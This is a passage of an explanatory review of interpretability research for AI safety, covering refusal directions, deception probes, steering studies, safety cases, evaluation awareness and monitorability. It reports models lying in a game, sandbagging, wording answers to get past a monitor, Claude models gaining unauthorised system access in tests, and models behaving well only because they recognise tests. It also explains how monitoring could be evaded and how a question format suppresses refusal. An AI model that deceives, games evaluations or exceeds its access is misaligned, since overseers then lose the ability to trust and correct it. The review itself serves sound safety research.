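However, Makelov and colleagues showed that gradient searches can find directions that the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing a prompt's text can change the model's activations along one of their independent directions. They acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

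Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of questions too incomplete to answer and of tasks the model cannot perform. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything.

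The style of the refusal differed by direction. Some directions produced warnings about harm, and others produced brief expressions of confusion or statements that the model isn't human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that one direction led a model to cite a lack of knowledge and another led it to cite safety.

Joad and colleagues explain the similar effects of steering using sparse autoencoder features, some shared by all 11 kinds of refusal and others specific to particular styles or subjects. Ablation revealed differences that steering did not. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. So whether one direction controls refusal depends partly on which refusals a researcher counts. Recognising that a question has no valid answer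 also seems to be separate from safety refusal. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 between the directions for the two.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text can help maintain a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one such model, steering along the refusal direction changed far fewer decisions when the original written reasoning stayed in place than when the model could write it again. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It found that whether a model would refuse could usually be decoded at the very start of its reasoning, and that the deliberation that followed had limited influence. Both findings can be true, because the reasoning may mostly follow an early decision in a normal run and still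 help preserve that decision when an experimenter tries to change it.

### Which requests trigger refusal

Finding the refusal direction supports a claim about how models carry out refusals on the kinds of request that researchers tested. It doesn't establish which other requests models will refuse, because that depends on the earlier computation that moves the activations along the direction.

Changing the format of a question can keep the refusal direction from activating. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, took multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from a standard safety benchmark and also asked them as open questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the open questions in most of ten attempts. It almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of those questions, and it answered them correctly about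 as often as questions it had never refused.

| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | about 0.34 |
| Often-refused questions, open format | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless requests | about 0.03 |

In the toy refusal model, this would be a request on which h itself stays near 0, so no override is needed. Competition from the heads that select an answer letter seems to be part of the cause. Ablating ten of these heads raised the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal only slightly, from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads did little. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was weaker throughout.

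Changing the format of a request can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of matched harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when the format was altered. They tried to explain the change with a probe on the model's activations, but withdrew the explanation when it failed. A test that used only the harmful requests would have recorded the change as an improvement.

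## What does locating deception inside a model show?

Readers can usually tell from a chat whether the model refused, but it is harder to tell whether it deceived somebody. Deception depends on what the model took to be true and what it was trying to achieve, and the text may show neither. Calling a mechanism a "deception circuit" or a "deception feature" therefore relies heavily on the sixth premise, that the name describes what the mechanism does.

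### Different ways to say something false

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. Many false statements don't fit this definition:

| Kind | Example | Does the model take the statement to be false? | Is it trying to mislead someone? |
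|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | It gives an answer that events after its training have made wrong | No | No |
| Instructed lie | It answers a factual question wrongly because the user asked it to | Probably | Usually not |
| Role-play | It speaks as a flat-earther | Unclear | Usually not |
| Trained reflex | It gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice | Unclear | Probably not |
| Strategic deception | It does badly on a test so that its developers will deploy it | Yes | Yes |

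A model can also mislead by leaving something out, without saying anything false. And it can withhold information without misleading anyone, for example by saying that it can't share a password.

Smith and colleagues compare trained reflexes to an opossum playing dead, and strategic deception to a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will conclude. They care most about the strategic kind because a model that set out to mislead its developers might also try to defeat their tests. But instructed lies and role-play are much easier to produce, so researchers often study those instead.

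### A probe learns the contrast in its examples

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of deception probe introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). The probe's training examples pair each sentence, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, with two system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each sentence so that the probe can't simply learn whether the sentence is true.

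The researchers supply the sentence in each of these examples, so the model doesn't choose its words or mislead anyone. The probe learns whatever distinguishes a model told to act deceptively from one told to act honestly.

How well a probe detects lies depends heavily on the prompts used to train it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for 2.7%. When the prompts described lying under pressure, for instance, the probe got better at detecting that kind of lie.

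A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on three models playing 15 characters, such as a medieval physician, who deny established facts. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, so the probes could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

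To find out why, the researchers wrote questions that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one set, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer. In another set, false answers were more probable than true ones, and in a third, the character privately believed something false. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests.

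A new linear probe, trained on data that included answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. This suggests that the earlier probes failed more because of their training examples than because they were simple. But even this probe relies on von Klinski and colleagues' definition of a lie, which covers any statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the model is playing a character. They chose this definition because users see the same false content either way. Someone looking for strategic deception would count many of the resulting detections as false alarms.

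### Truth under instructions to lie

It can be hard to say what a probe has found, even when a model has simply been told to lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, with instructions to be honest, instructions to be dishonest, or no instruction about honesty. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from about 97% to 10% when it was told to be dishonest.

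In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe could predict the model's answer from middle-layer activations under honest, dishonest and neutral instructions. Sparse autoencoder features changed much more between the honest and dishonest conditions than between the honest and neutral ones, mostly in the early-to-middle layers. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the factual information and changes its answer later.

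The probe result doesn't establish that the model represents the true answer while giving a false one, though that is possible. If a model always gives the opposite of the true answer, any probe that predicts the model's answer also predicts the truth once the probe's output is reversed. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two the model represents. The feature changes could also partly reflect the wording of the prompts, since only the dishonest prompt contains words such as "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Patching activations between conditions could help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include any causal interventions.

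### Two steering experiments that disagree

Steering tests causes, but two steering studies of "deception features" reached opposite results. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), models played a game in which one player secretly led the minority team and won by getting elected. The other players asked the model directly which team it was on. All 38 models tested in the main version lied at least once.

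The researchers then steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, many with labels related to deception. The model still lied about its team whether they turned the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature all the way down or all the way up. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself worked.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports that the ten most common deception features in Qwen3-4B formed a connected cluster. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how features influence one another. Two of the ten features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", fed into more of the cluster than the other eight did. Steering these two down together turned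 100% of deceptive replies into non-deceptive ones, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs from the ten.

| | *The Secret Agenda* | *Transcoders for Investigating Deception* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-4B |
| Behaviour | Lying about a team in order to win a game | Withholding a key that the system prompt says should stay hidden |
| Choice of features | By label | Traced from words such as "hidden", and kept if steering changed an answer |
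| Control | A feature for an unrelated topic | Other deception features |
| Result of turning features down | The lying continued | The model revealed the key |

The difference in behaviour could explain much of the disagreement. Lim and colleagues counted any reply that left out the key as deceptive, which would include an honest "I can't share that". Most of their features have names like "secret", "hidden" and "confidentiality", and only two contain the word "deception". Turning down features for secrecy unsurprisingly makes a model reveal a secret, but this provides little evidence about lying.

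The feature names are not very stable. One of the two central features appears in the list three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality", and the total of 112 features includes all three entries.

The choice of features and controls also made a large effect more likely. The list included only features that had already changed an answer when steered, and the comparison groups contained no unrelated features. The steering was strong too. Taken literally, the formula changes an activation of 1 to −4, although 0 would be enough to switch the feature off. Steering the top ten features up should have made the model more secretive, but half of the replies that had withheld the key now revealed it. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model in general.

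The negative result in the game has its own problems. The prompt told the model to play "ruthlessly to win", which gave it a strong reason to keep lying. Avoiding the subject of bananas is also a much easier change than giving up a winning strategy. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials on most models, and they did find exceptions. Turning three features down together occasionally stopped the lying, although the replies became barely coherent. Turning up the feature "People falling for deception or trickery" could make a model lie where it otherwise hadn't.

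A third experiment suggests that the labels were a large part of the problem. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model in the game. He computed directions from the difference between the model's honest and deceptive replies instead of choosing features by name. Some of the deceptive replies followed an instruction to deceive, while others were spontaneous, in scenarios that gave the model an incentive to mislead but no instruction.

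In cases where the model normally made something up without being told to, steering against the direction from instructed deception made 96.6% of replies honest. Steering against the direction from spontaneous deception made 86.2% honest, and random directions made 35% honest. The sample was small (the percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29), but the gap from the random directions is large. Steering can evidently reduce lying in a model like this. The game is therefore better evidence against trusting feature labels than against steering, although the two studies also used different scenarios and interventions.

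Automatic labels usually describe the text on which a feature is active, so a "deception" feature may respond to stories about con artists but play no role when the model itself lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most of the deception-labelled features they checked in a Gemma model stayed inactive while the model lied in the game. The one that was reliably active had a label about secrecy.

Results were better on a different task, separating prompts on which Llama carried out an insider trade from those on which it refused. But the features that separated these best had names such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". These features may distinguish trading from not trading, rather than deception from honesty.

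### Moving a probe to other kinds of lie

Some deception probes work well on cases far from their training examples. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which was trained on simple facts and instructions, achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). But it also sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

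The same method gave very uneven results on Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to lie about facts it knows. The average over ten datasets was 0.689. Choosing the best prompt pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice required seeing the results first.

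Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations nearly always contained something that separated the deceptive replies from the honest ones, but the general probe had often learned something else. What the same-dataset probes detected may not have been deception, since a probe can use any difference between the two groups.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to expose such failures, with lies that differ in their subject and in the model's reason for telling them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of its datasets. They trained them partly on DolusChat, a separate collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. These are the results for a logistic-regression probe about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 24B:

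| Kind of lie | AUROC | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
| Choosing a wrong answer when the right one could help do harm | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% |

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since the probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. *Liars' Bench* had found a similar AUROC of 0.12 with another model. A false denial of hazardous knowledge resembles an ordinary safe refusal, which might explain the reversal. Reversing the probe's scores would raise this AUROC to 0.87 but lower the one in the first row to 0.16.

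Moustafa and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, but their figures imply a minimum. Let f be the share of honest replies that the probe flags. In the first row, 99% of lies scored above the threshold and a share 1 − f of honest replies scored below it. A lie therefore outscored an honest reply in at least 0.99 × (1 − f) of all pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which this happens, so

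0.84 ≥ 0.99 × (1 − f), which gives f ≥ 0.15

Even on the dataset where it did best, the probe flagged at least about 15% of honest replies. It caught 76% of the lies in the third row, the wrong answers, but by the same calculation it also flagged at least 59% of honest replies there, so it distinguished the two poorly.

Different kinds of lie can have something in common inside a model even when a probe trained on one fails on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, didn't transfer to those five. But a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them, so a shared direction did exist. That result doesn't show how the probe would do on a kind of lie absent from its training.

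Instructed lies also seem to be a poor substitute for spontaneous ones when training probes. Luikham found that probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed examples with 98.0% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies), while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3% on spontaneous examples. When asked to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, the classifier trained on instructed examples recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of omissions.

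The best place to detect deception differed from the best place to compute a steering direction. A probe for spontaneous deception was barely better than chance at the last token before the reply, yet directions computed there were the most effective for steering. The fact that a direction steers well therefore doesn't show that it would make a good monitor.

### Why good examples are scarce

Better examples would help with many of these problems, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have any they can confidently label as strategic deception.

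A behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned habit. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or just picked up a habit of wording. To find out, researchers would have to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes with what the model expects the monitor to conclude.

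The model may also be playing along with a story. In one prompt from a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion.

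A prompt sometimes changes what a model takes to be true. When told it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen when questioned. Smith and colleagues think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

A wrong answer to a harmful question can be equally ambiguous. When a user told Gemma 3 27B that the correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, Gemma gave a wrong letter and told the user it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. Anyone scoring only the letter would count this as deception, even though Gemma disclosed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Goel and colleagues traced similar wrong answers to interference between attention signals, which doesn't look like a decision to lie either. Probes may do badly on such datasets partly because many of the examples aren't lies.

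The proposed workarounds only partly help. Researchers can look for any statement that the model takes to be false, whatever its purpose, but they still have to work out what it takes to be true. They can use cases where the model writes out a plan to deceive, but a detector trained on those might recognise only written plans. They can also train a model to have a known hidden behaviour, but this doesn't show whether the behaviour is strategic.

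Perfect labels might not be enough to locate deception, because it may not have a single mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare a deceptive model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may search through possible moves without having a component for discovered attacks. Similarly, "deception" could accurately describe a pattern in a model's behavior without corresponding to anything inside it.

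### What an imperfect detector is worth

Deception detectors can still be useful. Smith and colleagues themselves say that a detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risk, provided that researchers can show the signal is real. How much a detector helps depends on how common lies are.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and that 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie. These would be the results for 100,000 replies:

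| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 95 |
| Honest replies | 99,900 | 999 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. If half of all replies were lies, as in many test sets, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A good result on a balanced test set can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will do in use.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time would be a poor reason to accuse a model of lying, but it can be a good reason to look more closely. Someone who read the 1,094 flagged replies would see 95 of the 100 lies without having to read the other 98,906. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 lies and 10 honest replies, so nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two probes trained on similar examples probably wouldn't,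 so it would be better to combine a probe with something different, such as reading the model's written reasoning. (Inferring that a model is honest because no detector went off is much riskier.)

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this kind of selective review during training. A probe sent suspicious replies to a simulated expensive reviewer, who preferred the truth. All the others went to a cheap reviewer, who chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The models then learned from the reviewers' preferences.

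With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception after training made up 34% of replies from a model with one billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. Even 14% is far more than one might expect from a 1% miss rate, probably because the cheap reviewer's choices rewarded the lies the probe missed. The probe also had to be trained on the same kind of data it monitored. Otherwise, it flagged so many honest replies that sending them all to the expensive reviewer became impractical.

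## How much weight can a safety claim put on a circuit?

A probe that misses some lies can still make a model safer, as long as nobody treats the lack of a warning as proof of honesty. The value of a circuit likewise depends on the claim it has to support. Developers can set out their claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Some of these claims require very little evidence from a circuit, while others require more than anyone can currently provide.

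### From one incident to a whole model

| Claim | What the evidence must establish | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| "This mechanism contributed to that incident" | Changing the mechanism would have changed what the model did | One run |
| "This monitor catches some bad behaviour" | The monitor flags real cases, with a tolerable number of false alarms | Cases like those used to test it |
| "The model will refuse such requests" | The refusal mechanism activates every time and nothing overrides it | Every request of that kind, tried or not |
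| "The model has no deceptive mechanism" | A search would have found one if it existed | Every part of the model, and every input that might activate it |

An incident is the easiest case because it has already happened. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), partly to poor operational security. It also names two problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

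To show that a mechanism contributed, researchers could restart the model just before the harmful action, suppress the mechanism and see whether the model still takes that action. They would also need to suppress random components for comparison, since a badly disrupted model may not complete any action. They wouldn't need to show that the mechanism works the same way on other inputs, or that it was the only cause. A correctly configured test environment might also have prevented the harm, but motivated reasoning could still have been one of the causes. If the model still took the action, the result would be harder to interpret, because self-repair can hide a real contribution.

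A monitor can rely on a pattern that accompanies bad behaviour without causing it, like the attention heads that predicted which rule a bracket model would follow but did not produce that behaviour. The word "some" also makes the claim easy to satisfy, since one genuine catch is enough. A more useful claim would give the share of bad behaviour caught, the rate of false alarms and the kinds of case these figures cover. Deception probes did very well on some kinds of lie and worse than chance on others. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

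The claim about refusal is harder to support because it covers requests that nobody has tried, and because it depends heavily on which requests count as "such" requests. Epifantsev and colleagues studied hazardous questions in open and multiple-choice versions, and a claim based on the open versions would not have held for the multiple-choice ones. A single exception refutes "will refuse", so a careful developer would claim a refusal rate instead. The developer can estimate that rate directly by running the model on a sample of requests, without knowing anything about circuits. The circuit is more useful for suggesting where to look for exceptions.

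The evidence that a model has no deceptive mechanism depends on how likely the search was to find one. If the search would probably have missed it, finding nothing is weak evidence that none exists.

### What an empty search is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model contains a deceptive mechanism. Let m be the miss rate, the chance that the search finds nothing when a mechanism is there. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists is

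p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%:

| Miss rate of the search | Probability of a mechanism after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 18.4% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

The search results are identical in all four rows. A team that doesn't know its miss rate can't tell which row applies, so it can't say how reassuring the search should be.

Researchers can estimate the miss rate by planting mechanisms in models and counting how often investigators fail to find them. But planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. They may also differ in kind, just as instructed lies proved a poor substitute for spontaneous ones when researchers trained probes.

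The unexplained part of the model also raises the miss rate. Suppose the search covers a fraction c of the places where the mechanism could be, and detects a mechanism in those places with probability s. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere,

m = 1 − c × s

With c = 0.8 and s = 0.95, the miss rate is 24%. Even a perfect detector would miss 20% of mechanisms, because it covers only 80% of the model.

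Researchers can't simply use the share of a model's behaviour that they have explained as an estimate of c. Faithfulness scores and similar measures are averages, so a mechanism that activates once in a million prompts hardly affects them. The unexplained remainder could be harmless noise or could contain the rare behaviour the search was meant to find.

Even a true claim that a model contains no "deceptive mechanism" might not show that the model won't deceive people. If Smith and colleagues are right that deception may have no dedicated mechanism, the model could still deceive by using the same planning and knowledge of people that it uses for everything else.

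### The hope of a complete list

If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could check the list for anything dangerous. This idea is called enumerative safety. Google DeepMind discussed this hope in April 2025, along with safety cases that would use knowledge of how a model works to argue that it is safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for interpretability the same year. He called people's ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He saw a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand these systems "before models reach an overwhelming level of power".

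Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. In an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" because models are too complex and messy. He saw no realistic way to understand enough of them to "give the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". But he also said that interpretability had already produced things useful for safety and could produce many more.

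Amodei explains why success would be valuable and Nanda explains why it is unlikely to be complete, and both can be right. But a developer deciding now whether to release a model can use only the understanding that exists, however promising the research is.

The pessimism depends partly on how tangled networks are. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the early evidence for this. He helped to find one of the best-known examples of the supposed tangle, a "car" feature that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks the network wasn't storing the car there, because nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons.

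Cammarata also retrained the old image model in which researchers had found the tangle, using the same size and training data but a slightly improved architecture. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also gives a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

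This is encouraging for anyone trying to explain a particular behaviour, since it suggests that researchers can work with a model's own neurons. It does less for enumerative safety. In a model with a million neuron poles, 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained poles. The verb circuit that Arora and colleagues found had only about a hundred neurons, so the unexplained part could hold many mechanisms of that size. (Nothing suggests that it does, but the estimate can't rule it out.)

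Knowing what each neuron does doesn't tell you what the neurons do together. The function of induction heads was well understood, but Wang and colleagues found that they served a different function in the IOI circuit.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, returns to the field's original reasons for studying mechanisms, which included explaining and anticipating problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. It also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished architectures. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raises its average prediction error by only 2.9%. This supports the view that a few activations account for most of a model's performance on ordinary text. But the 2.9% figure is another average, and a safety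 claim may depend on the rare inputs where a weak activation matters.

### Working with partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped aiming for a complete explanation of how a model works. The team now chooses a safety problem and a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for it, then uses the simplest method that works. It considers near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach", but doesn't rule out that it could succeed with more time.

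The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain the change. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately these networks reconstructed a model's activations and how few features they needed. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be for any practical purpose. The team learned more by testing the prediction that a classifier built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data. It mostly didn't. Researchers risk making the same mistake with faithfulness scores, since they can't tell from a better score which safety claims it can support.

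Some critics think the new approach gives up too much. One commenter on the post objected that whole areas of AI safety research no longer even aim to solve misalignment, and that major scientific discoveries rarely come from plans to have an impact within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. They disagree about research priorities, and neither gives evidence that today's methods can show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

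A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. He notes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has moved towards the two of the four claims that require the least of a mechanism.

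The survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, compares the trade-offs of six research orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones, without declaring one correct. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of mechanistic interpretability, and warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly". They also say that behavioural methods on their own are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

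### Models that recognise tests

The best argument for using internal evidence, despite these limits, is that behavioural evidence is getting worse. A behavioural test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test, and models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

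Considering the possibility isn't the same as acting on it, so the figure doesn't show that 96% of the results were misleading. But a simple calculation shows how bad the problem could be. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the misbehaviour rate that testers observe is

0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

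On average, 500 tests would produce one case of misbehaviour, compared with 25 in 500 real situations that the model recognised as real.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

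The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. It could be too low, because the intervention removed only part of the model's awareness, or too high, because the intervention may also have disrupted other things. Still, it gave the developers a good reason to distrust the 0%, and they didn't need a circuit to get it. Nanda (2025) uses the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods, because basic steering had worked better than more complex ones.

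Researchers have to suspect evaluation awareness before they can steer against it, but a more open-ended method can turn up things they weren't looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and a second to turn the description back into the activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, the better the pair scores. In the pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

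This training directly rewards descriptions only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings from the audit with independent methods. They also tested the technique on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents that could read the descriptions investigated that model more successfully than agents using the comparison methods.

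Evaluation awareness can affect internal evidence too. If a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, a mechanism for misbehaving may stay inactive during the test, and a search of the recorded activations won't find it. Researchers have to change the model's apparent situation, or suppress its evaluation awareness, before they can infer much from not finding such a mechanism.

Developers also monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write before acting, but this evidence is becoming weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models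 monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". An imperfect reading of activations becomes more valuable as these alternatives get worse, although its error rate stays the same.

### What a real risk assessment relied on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues for safety when it can't rule out a dangerous mechanism directly. Its argument about misalignment covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It consists of eight main claims about what the models can hide, how likely various kinds of misalignment are, how much harm they could do and whether safeguards would stop it. None of them is a claim that a particular mechanism is present or absent.

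Most of the other claims depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the argument, points out that many of the later claims infer low risk from a lack of observed misalignment. For example, Anthropic argues that it would probably have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models, that it noticed none, and that the new models were trained similarly.

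This is the same kind of inference as the one from an empty search. The absence of evidence is informative only if the models' covert capabilities are weak, because strong ones would make the miss rate high. So the claim about covert capabilities needs separate evidence. Anthropic couldn't support it just by saying that nobody had seen a model act covertly, because successful covert action would also go unseen. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

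Another part of the argument relies on repetition. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, and it would probably detect at least one. With n independent attempts, each with a probability q of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each of ten independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, so even a mediocre monitor could be enough. But the attempts would not be independent if the model acted only when it judged that nobody was watching. The monitor could then miss all ten for the same reason.

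Internal evidence could help most in checking the assumptions behind these inferences. If researchers read a model's activations and find an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, as they did in Claude Opus 4.6, a clean test result deserves less weight. The result deserves more weight if the model still behaves well after they suppress that suspicion. Both findings change the estimate of how often the tests miss bad behavior, but neither shows directly that the model is safe.

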